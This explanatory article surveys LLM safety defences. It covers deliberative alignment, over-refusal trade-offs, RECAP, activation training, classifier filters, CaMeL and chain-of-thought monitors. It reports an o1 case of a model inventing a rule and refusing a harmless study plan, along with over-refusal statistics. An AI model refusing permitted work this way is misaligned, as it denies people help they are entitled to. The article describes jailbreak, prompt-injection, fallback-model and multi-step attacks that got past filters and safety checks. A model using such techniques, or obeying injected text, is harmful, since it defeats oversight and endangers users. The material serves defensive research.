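How a model is used can matter more than its general reputation. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

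Good results on prompt-injection tests also don't guarantee that a model will refuse harmful requests from its own user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every published prompt-injection test. But when tested as an agent without the usual additional safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

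Reports of a zero attack success rate should include the sample size. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those are a random sample of the scenarios the agent will meet, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of them, at 95% confidence. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) discusses a system based on Opus 4.6 that withstood 6,000 attempts. By the same reasoning, its failure rate per attempt could be as high as 0.05%, and a more skilled attacker might do better. Willison still advises against using such a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

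## Training a model to reason about safety

Longer reasoning helps most when a model has a clear rule to apply. A developer can use this by teaching the model written safety rules and training it to reason about them before it answers. OpenAI did this with its first reasoning models and called the method deliberative alignment.

### How deliberative alignment works

Earlier safety training also started from written rules, but developers used the rules only to label answers as good or bad. The model never saw the rules and had to infer them from labelled examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives this as one reason why models fell for jailbreaks and also refused harmless requests. Another was that they had to answer at once. The new method has four steps:

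1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives the model prompts on sensitive topics, along with the safety rules for each topic. The model writes chains of thought that refer to the rules, followed by answers. A scoring model that also has the rules filters out the poor ones.
3. OpenAI deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model to imitate the remaining chains of thought and answers. The model now has to recall the rules from memory.
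4. In a round of reinforcement learning, the scoring model rewards answers that follow the rules.

People write the rules, but they don't have to write or label the chains of thought. Because the model has memorised the rules, the developer also doesn't need to put a long policy before every request.

In OpenAI's main example, a user uses a simple code to ask for a payment method that the police can't trace. The o1 model decodes the request in its chain of thought, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, recognises the trick and refuses.

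A model can also misremember the rules. OpenAI's (2024) system card for o1 describes a user who wanted a study plan for a university application. In its chain of thought, the model invented a rule that such help counts as academic cheating, and it refused.

### Two errors to balance

A safety-trained model can err by answering a harmful request, which the attack success rate measures, or by refusing a harmless one, which the over-refusal rate measures. Either rate is easy to lower on its own. For example, a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

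Suppose a developer tests two models on 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests:

| | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 (30%) | 20 (10%) |
| Model B | 30 (15%) | 110 (55%) |

Model B gives half as many harmful answers as model A, but it is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anyone could get the same results from model A by tossing a coin before each answer and refusing on heads. This would stop half of the 60 harmful answers and half of the 180 helpful ones.

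Wrongful refusals become a bigger problem when most users are harmless. If 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, switching from A to B prevents 15 harmful answers but leads to about 45,000 more refusals of harmless requests.

OpenAI reported that o1 improved on both errors compared with GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training. The system card gives these figures:

| Error | GPT-4o | o1 |
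|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers on a difficult set of text requests | 28.7% | 8% |
| Refusals of harmless text requests that sound harmful | 7.6% | 6% |
| Unsafe answers to requests with images | 1% | 4% |
| Refusals of harmless requests with images | 52% | 4% |

Unsafe text answers fell sharply, while text refusals fell by only four of the 250 harmless prompts in the XSTest test. With images, o1 became slightly less safe and far more willing to help. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so these figures can't show how much of the change came from deliberative alignment.

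### What followed

Reasoning about rules did not make the decisions robust to rewording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. The model refused the request whose wording hinted at harm and answered the other in full. It had learned to judge the user's apparent intent, and the change in wording altered that judgment.

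For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI kept the first stages of deliberative alignment and changed the reward. The new reward is

$$r = h \times s$$

where $h$ is a score for helpfulness and $s$ a score for safety, both from 0 to 1. A detailed answer that clearly breaks the rules gets $s = 0$ and earns nothing. A bare refusal might get $s = 1$ but only $h = 0.1$, for a reward of 0.1. A safe, general answer with $h = 0.6$ earns 0.6, so the model does best by giving as much help as the rules allow.

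On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points when the intent was unclear and 10 when it was malicious. To isolate the effect of the new method, Yuan and colleagues also trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of answers safe from the model trained with the new method, against 87% from the refusal-trained one. The larger gain was in helpfulness, with reviewers finding the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other's in 30%.

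Other researchers have applied deliberative alignment to small open models by training them on examples written by a stronger reasoning model. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) combined seven of these teacher models with six student models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A larger or safer teacher didn't reliably produce a safer student. Training on the smallest teacher's examples reduced the 14-billion-parameter student's scores on general tests by about half.

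The students were also inconsistent. When one gave an unsafe answer, Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to the same request, and often more than half were safe. Unsafe answers tended to come with internal states closer to those of the original, untrained student. By choosing the answer whose internal states were least like the original's from each set of eight, they cut attack success by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. This method requires generating eight answers instead of one, and it lowered scores by about 8% in maths and 11% in general knowledge.

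### Whether the reasoning makes the decision

Deliberative alignment assumes that a model's reasoning helps it decide whether to refuse. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (June 2026), Ri, Panigrahi and Arora tested this on four open-weight reasoning models. They used 2,500 harmful requests, most of them jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless ones, many of which sound harmful. They chose difficult sets because the models already did very well on some of the standard ones. Four separate classifiers judged whether each final answer was a refusal.

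| Model | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% |

The ranking on one error is the exact reverse of the ranking on the other.

#### Predicting the outcome from one token

At each token, a transformer holds an internal state, which is a long list of numbers. Ri and colleagues took the final-layer state at the first token of the reasoning trace, $h_0$, and trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict whether the model would refuse:

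$$P(\text{refusal}) = \sigma(w \cdot h_0 + b)$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted the probe on some requests and tested it on others.

They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability of refusal to a random request the model refused than to a random one it answered. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The probe scored 0.84 to 0.95, and its accuracy, averaged over refusals and answers, was 76% to 88%. A probe given only the first word the model wrote did little better than guessing. The signal was weak through most of the request and strengthened sharply near its end, before the models had written anything.

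#### Cutting the reasoning short

To find out when the outcome becomes fixed, the researchers generated eight traces for each request and cut them at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their length. From every cut, the model produced eight final answers. If $q$ is the share of those answers that are refusals, the variation is

$$V = 4q(1-q)$$

which is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. A split of seven to one gives 0.44. The average was already below 0.2 at the 20% cut, so more than half of the cuts must have produced eight matching answers, and it fell further at later cuts. Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of a trace.

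The formula alone doesn't establish this, because it only compares responses from the same cut with each other. A trace that led to eight answers at the 20% cut and eight refusals at the end would score 0 at both points.

In another experiment that helps fill this gap, the researchers looked for points where the text of a trace swung between favouring refusal and favouring an answer, and sampled 100 final answers from before and after each swing. Only 15% to 34% of traces had any swing. Of the swings, 71% to 92% had no statistically significant effect on the share of refusals, and about three-quarters came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. The few swings that had an effect nearly always moved the outcome in the direction of the text, so these models do sometimes deliberate.

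#### Turning thinking on and off

Ri and colleagues also ran every request 32 times with thinking and 32 times without. The majority decision was the same in both modes for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the set of requests. With thinking on, Qwen, Olmo and Phi tended to answer more of both the harmful and the harmless requests, while GPT-OSS tended to refuse more of both. None of the four model families improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

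Nor did any of the nine defences they tried. Three of these insert safety reminders or checks into the reasoning, and six retrain the model. The table shows some of the larger reductions in attack success. The last column is a calculation from their figures, and gives the over-refusal rate that a model would have if it reached the same attack success rate by refusing extra requests at random:

| Model and defence | Attack success | Over-refusal | Over-refusal with random refusals |
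|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, short safety reminder | 70.6% → 30.7% | 21.2% → 49.1% | 65.7% |
| Phi, short safety reminder | 47.3% → 31.9% | 38.5% → 71.9% | 58.5% |
| Qwen, retrained on its own safe traces | 86.9% → 30.9% | 6.0% → 44.6% | 66.6% |
| Olmo, rewarded for matching its caution to the risk | 70.6% → 17.7% | 21.2% → 49.9% | 80.2% |

Three of these results are better than random refusal would have produced, so the extra refusals fell more heavily on harmful requests. That doesn't necessarily mean the models got better at judging requests, because a model that can already partly tell which requests are risky can produce the same pattern just by becoming more cautious. The reminder made Phi worse than random refusal would have.

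### What an early decision does and does not prove

A successful probe shows that a model's internal state contains information about the outcome, but testing whether the model uses that information requires an experiment that changes the state. An accuracy of 76% to 88% also means that the probe was wrong on 12% to 24% of requests, and those may be the borderline cases where reasoning matters most.

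An early decision can still be a good one. By the first token of the trace, the model has already run the whole request through all its layers, and some requests are clear enough to judge at once. Ri and colleagues accept this. Their comparison of thinking on and off is stronger evidence against the value of deliberation than early decisions are, because it directly measures whether thinking improves the decisions.

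Even that result is compatible with OpenAI's gains, because Ri and colleagues compared each model with itself, whereas OpenAI compared two models with different training. Practice in reasoning about safety rules could improve the judgement a model forms while reading a request, even if the trace it then writes changes little.

The four models have between 7 and 20 billion parameters. The team found the same early separation of refusals from answers in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but did not test large closed models such as o1 or GPT-5, which may deliberate more.

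### Training on deliberately flawed reasoning

If the opening of a trace has so much influence, a bad opening is dangerous. Peng, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2026, first published in October 2025). When a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model continued from 200 words written by a much less safe model, its share of safe answers fell from 72% to 35%. Good openings helped weak models. The smallest model's share of safe answers rose from 14% to 51% when it continued from the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning.

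Their remedy, RECAP, trains a model to recover from bad openings. It adds one change to ordinary reinforcement learning:

1. For about half of the safety prompts, the trace starts with up to 500 words of flawed reasoning from another model. On harmful requests, this text argues for answering. On harmless ones, it argues for refusing.
2. The model continues the trace and writes an answer.
3. A reward depends on the final answer alone, so a model that follows the flawed opening scores badly.
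4. Training adjusts only the tokens the model wrote itself, so it never learns to produce the flawed text.

Users never see this text, because the flawed openings appear only in training. Peng and colleagues used 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that tend to attract refusals, and 3,000 maths problems with no flawed openings. The table gives scores out of 100 for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Higher is better throughout:

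| Test | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety on openly harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| The same, with unsafe reasoning inserted | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
| Safety against jailbreaks | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| Helpfulness on harmless requests (XSTest) | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |
| Competition maths | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model safer but also made it refuse more often, while RECAP reduced both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. None of the nine defences in the Princeton study reduced both, although Ri and colleagues didn't test RECAP.

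The over-refusal result needs a harder test, because XSTest is fairly easy for current models. GPT-OSS-20B refuses only 8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest but 58% of those in OR-Bench-Hard, one of the sets that Ri and colleagues used. o1's small improvement on XSTest needs a harder test for the same reason.

Peng and colleagues also tested attacks designed to target RECAP. When the attacker controlled the entire reasoning trace, the 8-billion-parameter model still gave safe answers 98% of the time, compared with 70% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Repeatedly forcing it to restart its reasoning lowered its safety score only to 97%. Five kinds of jailbreak absent from its training were more effective, succeeding 12% to 21% of the time. The attacks on the trace followed a fixed procedure, so they were a weaker test than an attacker that learns from the model's responses would be.

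RECAP adds little compute at inference, since the trained models write about as many tokens as before. But the developer has to generate flawed reasoning and choose how many prompts should open with it. When every harmful prompt in training had a flawed opening, the model didn't learn to start safely on its own, and its safety score fell. More flawed openings also increased over-refusal, and openings of 700 words made both problems worse. Using safe openings instead left the model less safe than ordinary training did, probably because it could earn the reward by following them.

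The RECAP paper reports that the method makes models reflect on their own reasoning more often. That isn't enough to prove real deliberation, because in the Princeton results most changes of direction in a trace did not change the final decision.

### Making internal states match across rewordings

Another remedy leaves the decision early and tries to improve it there. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, May 2026) starts from pairs of prompts, each containing a plain harmful request and the same request disguised by a jailbreak. If the model refuses the plain version, it should also refuse the disguised one.

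The two prompts share almost no text, but both end with the same few formatting tokens, about six in all, that mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reasoning. Training adjusts the model so that its internal states at those tokens match in both cases. It minimises

$$L = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\left\lVert h_{\text{new}}(\text{disguised})[\ell,t] - h_{\text{old}}(\text{plain})[\ell,t]\right\rVert^2$$

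where $\ell$ runs over the layers, $t$ over the shared tokens, $h_{\text{old}}$ is the internal state of the original model and $h_{\text{new}}$ that of the model in training. A similar term for ordinary harmless prompts keeps the rest of the model's behaviour from drifting. For jailbreaks, about 100 pairs and 100 harmless prompts were enough, and nobody had to write any answers.

The researchers compared this with output-based training on the same pairs, in which the model learns to reproduce the whole trace and answer that the original model gave to the plain request. For every defended model, they then trained a separate attacker by reinforcement learning. The attacker had 40 attempts at each forbidden request, and the table gives the share of requests on which at least one attempt worked. It also shows the loss on MMLU, the set of exam questions, as a measure of general ability:

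| Model | Attack success, no defence | Internal states | Outputs | MMLU loss, internal states | MMLU loss, outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 7.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 30% | 5.3 points | 1.0 point |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 14% | 36% | 3.5 points | 2.1 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 33% | 57% | 2.7 points | 0.4 points |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% | 15% | 5.8 points | 2.4 points |

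Matching internal states protected four of the five models much better than output-based training did, but it reduced general ability more on all five. Output-based training was the better choice for GPT-OSS-20B, because it protected the model equally well with less than a third of the loss in general ability. MMLU doesn't measure whether a model has started to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a developer would need to measure over-refusal separately.

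Prompt injection was harder to stop. On one benchmark, fixed attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 0.7% of the time after training on internal states and 2.5% after training on outputs. An attacker trained against the defended model, with eight attempts per task, succeeded on 59% and 94% of tasks respectively. Eight independent attempts at the fixed rates would have succeeded on about 5% and 18%, so most of the increase came from the attacker adapting to the defence. On Gemma, neither method offered much protection from such an attacker.

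To find where the defence takes effect, Shah and colleagues replaced each defended model's reasoning with a trace in favour of answering, taken from the undefended model. Models trained on internal states still refused at least 98% of the jailbreaks. Most of the models trained on outputs followed the substituted reasoning and answered.

The researchers also found a direction in the internal states that controls refusal. Pushing the original Qwen3-8B along it produced refusals, and pushing the defended model the opposite way removed its refusals. Because this experiment changes the model's state, which a probe does not, the results are evidence that the early state causes the decision.

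If a model decides before it reasons, an attacker can't easily undo the decision by tampering with the trace. But the trace can then support one action while the model takes another, which makes it less useful for explaining why the model refused. RECAP instead trains the model to correct itself while it reasons. No study has yet compared the two approaches under the same attacker, and both used small models, with at most 20 billion parameters.

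### Checks to run on a safety-trained model

A tester should measure attack success and over-refusal on the same version of the model with the same settings. The harmless requests should include difficult ones on the same subjects as the harmful ones. For example, a harmless question about how a poison works could be paired with a harmful request for help using it on someone. With 1,000 harmless requests and an over-refusal rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 1.9 points, and with 250 requests it doubles. If attack success falls and over-refusal rises, the defence should at least do better than refusing requests at random. Collecting several answers to each request will also show whether the model consistently refuses or answers it.

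The tester should word each harmful request in several ways, some blunt and some innocent-sounding, without changing the information requested, and then count the requests for which the model gives the forbidden details in response to at least one wording. The tester should judge answers by their content, not by whether they contain refusal phrases. Harmless requests need rewording too, since a model may refuse one only because of a single alarming word.

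The adaptive tester, whether a person or a program, should know which defence the model uses and be able to learn from failed attempts. For a fair comparison, the tester should get the same number of attempts against the model with and without the defence. If the supplier later changes the defence, the tester has to start again, because a tester trained on the old version may miss weaknesses in the new one.

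To find out whether reasoning changes decisions, a tester can run the same requests many times with thinking on and many times with it off, then count the decisions that change. Suppose that, across 1,000 harmful requests, thinking turns 80 harmful answers into refusals and 20 refusals into harmful answers. If, across 1,000 harmless requests, it also turns 50 refusals into helpful answers and 15 helpful answers into refusals, it has improved the model's judgement on both kinds of request. If it instead adds 70 refusals of harmless requests, it has mostly made the model more cautious.

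When a sentence in the trace mentions a safety concern, the tester can cut the trace just before and just after it and sample answers from both points. If the share of refusals is the same at both, the sentence had no effect on the decision. A model can fail this check and still have low error rates. Its developer can rely on those measured rates, but shouldn't present the trace as the reason for a refusal or lengthen the model's reasoning in the hope of safer decisions.

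## Adding checks that do not depend on the model's reasoning

Longer reasoning and safety training are both meant to improve the model's decisions. A builder also needs safeguards for when the model still decides wrongly, and the first to consider is a check on its answer.

### Checking answers with a verifier

A verifier runs a program against tests, recalculates a total or checks a proof line by line, so a persuasive but wrong explanation doesn't affect the result. Running the check is usually easy, and most of the work is in stating the task so that a program can check it. In mathematics, that work is getting easier. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its newest Claude models had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, putting it in a form that a computer can check.

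A verifier misses whatever its tests leave out, and this matters more when the model is usually wrong. Suppose a set of tests accepts every correct program and 10% of faulty ones. If the model writes a correct program 80% of the time, about 2% of the accepted programs are faulty. On a harder task where it succeeds only 5% of the time, about 66% of the accepted programs are faulty. Letting the model retry until a program passes doesn't change either figure.

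### Looking up facts

When no test exists, a builder can retrieve a trusted record and compare the model's claims with it, as Kempt and Lavie suggest. An ordinary program can compare exact details such as an order number, date or price, so the check doesn't depend on a model's reasoning.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested groups of AI agents on industrial maintenance tasks and found a failure that such a program would catch. When one agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for a different machine or period, and the agent that had made the request carried on regardless.

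Retrieval takes time, and somebody has to keep the records up to date. It can't catch a bad inference from correct facts. It also brings outside text into the prompt, which attackers can use for prompt injection.

### Filtering requests and responses

A filter is a separate classifier that labels text as allowed or forbidden. The best-documented examples are Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. Anthropic writes a "constitution" that defines what is allowed, then trains the filters on artificial examples based on it. The published versions cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

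The first version of Constitutional Classifiers had one filter for requests and another for responses. It added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. Attackers got past it with requests and responses that looked harmless when read separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single filter that reads the response alongside the request while the model is still writing.

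Anthropic compared the designs by offering people rewards for finding a single strategy that would work on eight forbidden questions. A strategy counted as high-risk if it got at least six answers with half the detail an unprotected model would give. People found 13 high-risk strategies in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The new design's rate was about half the old one's, but with such small counts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four.

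The single filter took about 50% more compute to run than the old pair, so the team split the work into two stages. A small filter screens everything and passes about a tenth of it to a larger one, which makes the decision. Many false alarms from the small filter are acceptable because each one leads only to a second check. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe that reads internal states the guarded model has already computed, so it adds almost no compute.

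This final version costs one-fortieth as much to run as the single filter and refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic instead of 0.38%. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a strategy that got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model gives. The filters are therefore hard to beat, but they may not be unbeatable, because experts outside the reward programme did find broadly effective strategies against the earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

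Filters that cover more topics interfere more with harmless work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes filters that pass requests on some topics, including cybersecurity, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. They triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) reports that in July the company added a filter that blocks one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is weak evidence of how well the filter blocks techniques its designers hadn't seen.

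The safeguards also affect users unevenly, which the average does not show. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent tests affected by the safeguards. A scientist could therefore trigger the filters far more often than the typical user. On a test of agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 was 17.6%. The overall rate of 22.0% implies that the filters diverted about 15% of the tasks.

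Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, has filters that raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, though Anthropic says they still trigger more often than Opus 5's. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the cybersecurity filters lowered the model's score by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, even though the affected tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

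### Capability-Routed Guard

A company that rents a closed model can't read its internal states or retrain it. Liu, Wu and Sakuma (2026), in *Capability-Routed Guard*, built a wrapper for this situation. The system, from August 2026, has five stages:

1. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the main tests, separates what the user is asking for from material around it, such as role-play or ready-made reasoning.
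2. The same model, with different instructions, scores the risk from 0 to 5.
3. The wrapper blocks high-risk requests. It sends uncertain ones to the main model with a tight limit on reasoning, and low-risk ones with no extra limit. If the first stage removed anything substantial, the main model sees only the cleaned-up request.
4. The smaller model checks whether the answer and any visible reasoning still match the original task.
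5. If the main model refuses a request that the wrapper judged harmless, a fallback model gives a short answer.

Liu and colleagues used five families of published attacks designed for reasoning models. The table gives attack success rates on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the averages calculated from their results:

| Defence | Average of the five families | Most successful family |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 100% |
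| Llama Guard 3, a model that labels unsafe text | 62.2% | 100% |
| SecurityLingua, which compresses a request to expose its intent | 45.4% | 91% |
| IntentionReasoner, which rewrites risky requests | 44.2% | 94% |
| Answer-Then-Check, which reviews a draft answer | 43.6% | 95% |
| Goal Priority, which tells the model to put safety first | 28.0% | 85% |
| Capability-Routed Guard | 3.6% | 12% |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, the wrapper kept the success rate of every attack family at or below 15%. Removing the check on the answer raised the hardest family's success rate from 12% to 26%. Replacing the structured analysis with a single filter raised over-refusal from 12.0% to 28.4%.

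These results have several limits. The main target models date from 2025. For o4-mini, the wrapper raised over-refusal on XSTest from 4.8% to 8.8%, which is 10 more refusals among 250 harmless prompts. The researchers measured delay only on attacks that the wrapper stopped, so the figures leave out the harmless requests that make up most traffic. An adaptive attack with full knowledge of the wrapper's instructions didn't raise the success rate, but the researchers tried it with only one of the five families.

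### When two layers fail together

Every stage of this wrapper that judges text is itself a language model, so the stages may make the same mistakes. For any filter with a model behind it,

$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) = P(\text{filter misses}) \times P(\text{model fails} \mid \text{filter misses})$$

Suppose the filter misses 5% of attacks and the model, tested alone, fails on 10%. Out of 1,000 attacks, the filter lets 50 through. If the failures are independent, the model fails on 5 of those, and 0.5% of attacks succeed. If the features that get an attack past the filter also make the model fail, the model could fail on all 50, and 5% of attacks succeed. If the model fails on 40% of what the filter misses, 2% of attacks succeed, four times the independent estimate.

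A builder can measure how often the model fails on attacks that the filter missed by collecting those attacks and running them on the model alone. The sample has to be large, because with 50 missed attacks and a 40% failure rate, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. An attacker who can test inputs against the whole system will also look for ones that beat both layers, so results from a fixed collection of attacks are likely to make the system look safer than it is.

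A filter that reasons like the model may share its weaknesses because both learned from similar text and process text as tokens. Unusual formatting or a well-disguised purpose can mislead both. In tests by Liu and colleagues, one attack family succeeded every time against unprotected Gemini and 98% of the time with Llama Guard 3 in front of it.

Guarding a model with a copy of itself isn't always worse than using a different model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro checked requests to another copy of itself, the hardest attacks succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 14% when o4-mini was the guard. Over-refusal was also lower, at 3.2% against 11.6%. Gemini may have been the better judge, and its guard copy had different instructions. A check's input can matter too. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe of internal states and a text filter picked up partly different signals, so the two worked better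 together than separately.

### Limits on what an agent may do

A permission limit can block a harmful action without detecting the attack or mistake behind it. An agent with read-only access to one folder can't delete files or open another folder, and a payment system that rejects orders above €60 caps the loss from any one order. These limits take time to set up, interrupt work when the agent needs approval, and prevent some legitimate tasks. Simple limits also don't stop harmful actions that they allow, such as sending confidential text through an email account the agent is permitted to use.

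*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which addresses this by controlling where data can go. CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the emails, web pages or files involved, and writes the whole plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted material but can't use tools. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and applies security rules before every action.

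Suppose Mara tells her assistant: "Order the toner Omar asks for in his email, for up to €60, and tell him when it will arrive." In simplified form, the plan might be:

```
email = read_email(sender="Omar", subject="printer")
toner = ask_second_model(email, "Which toner does he want?")
offer = find_offer(shop="usual supplier", item=toner)
if offer.price <= 60:
    order = buy(offer, deliver_to="office")
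    send_email(to="Omar", text="It arrives on " + order.date)
```

The builder adds two further checks: deliveries may go only to saved addresses, and the toner must be on the printer's parts list. Some mistakes still get through:

| What goes wrong | What stops it |
|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in the email asks for the company's invoices | The plan has no step that sends them |
| The email tricks the second model into naming a €900 laptop | The price condition and the parts list |
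| The planning model writes an invented delivery address | The rule about saved addresses |
| The second model names a toner that doesn't fit | The parts list |
| Omar wants cyan, but the second model answers "black" | Nothing, because both fit and cost under €60 |
| The planning model looks for an email from Oscar instead of Omar | Nothing, because CaMeL trusts the plan |

The last two are ordinary reasoning errors. Showing Mara the order before payment might catch both, though it would take some of her time. If an email has to go to an address found in untrusted text, a rule can also stop private data from being sent there. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains CaMeL's protection against an altered recipient this way.

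### What CaMeL costs and where it breaks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger drop in performance on their industrial tasks, where CaMeL lowered the task success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data, and the data then required a step that wasn't in the plan.

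Peters-Gill and colleagues also showed that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a group of agents. One agent may read a hostile sentence as data and pass it to a second agent in a message, which the second agent treats as instructions from its user, hostile sentence included. In their demonstration, the user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, and the last agent also emailed it to an outsider. Their extended version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

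They tested it on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, using 949 attacks per model and none of CaMeL's optional data rules:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
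| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

CaMeL's main protection doesn't require recognising an attack, which is a reason to accept its drawbacks even though it had almost nothing left to prevent for the two newest models in this test. A model that resists known attacks can still fail against a better one. CaMeL's protection relies on correct software, however, and its interpreter can lose track of some of the indirect ways untrusted data influences a value, so the current code may not always deliver the guarantee.

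The approach is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write branches in advance for situations such as a pop-up or a missing button. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

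Attackers can't add steps to these plans, but they can steer the agent into the wrong branch, for example with a fake button. Rules about data help less here because the same click might close a window or open a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second vision model to confirm what the first had seen, and designed attacks that exploited weaknesses in both checks.

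### Prompt-injection figures from late 2026

Leading models have become much harder to hijack even without this kind of design. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 (Fable 5.1 with looser filters) its most robust model so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark. When the company tested Fable 5.1 as a browser agent, attacks succeeded 2.64% of the time without an added automatic safety check and never with it. The older Opus 4.8 did much worse without added safeguards, though the tests may differ in difficulty.

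The filters against misuse sometimes made attacks easier, because when triggered they passed the task to a fallback model that was easier to hijack. Of the 29 successful browser attacks on Fable 5.1, 21 worked on a fallback model, usually Opus 4.8. In the coding tests, all the successful attacks worked on a fallback model. Falling back to a more robust model, or stopping the task, would avoid this.

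When no attack succeeds in a safety test, the result covers only the attacks that were tried. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of the automatic safety check in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time, on a small sample.

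His attack led the agent through a series of reasonable-looking steps that ended with it running the attacker's code. The attack included no instruction to do anything harmful, so a filter looking for hostile instructions would have found nothing. Running the agent's code in an isolated environment, without access to passwords or other files, would have limited the damage even though every other check had failed.

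## Reading a model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour

A filter that examines only requests and actions can miss a harmful plan made of innocent-looking steps. If the model writes down why it is taking those steps, a person or a second model may spot the plan by reading this reasoning trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes a monitor as an automated system that reads the trace along with other relevant information and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or investigate further. Some traces are easy to flag, such as "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to", the paper's example of a model that has fallen for prompt injection.

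### Why sound reasoning isn't enough

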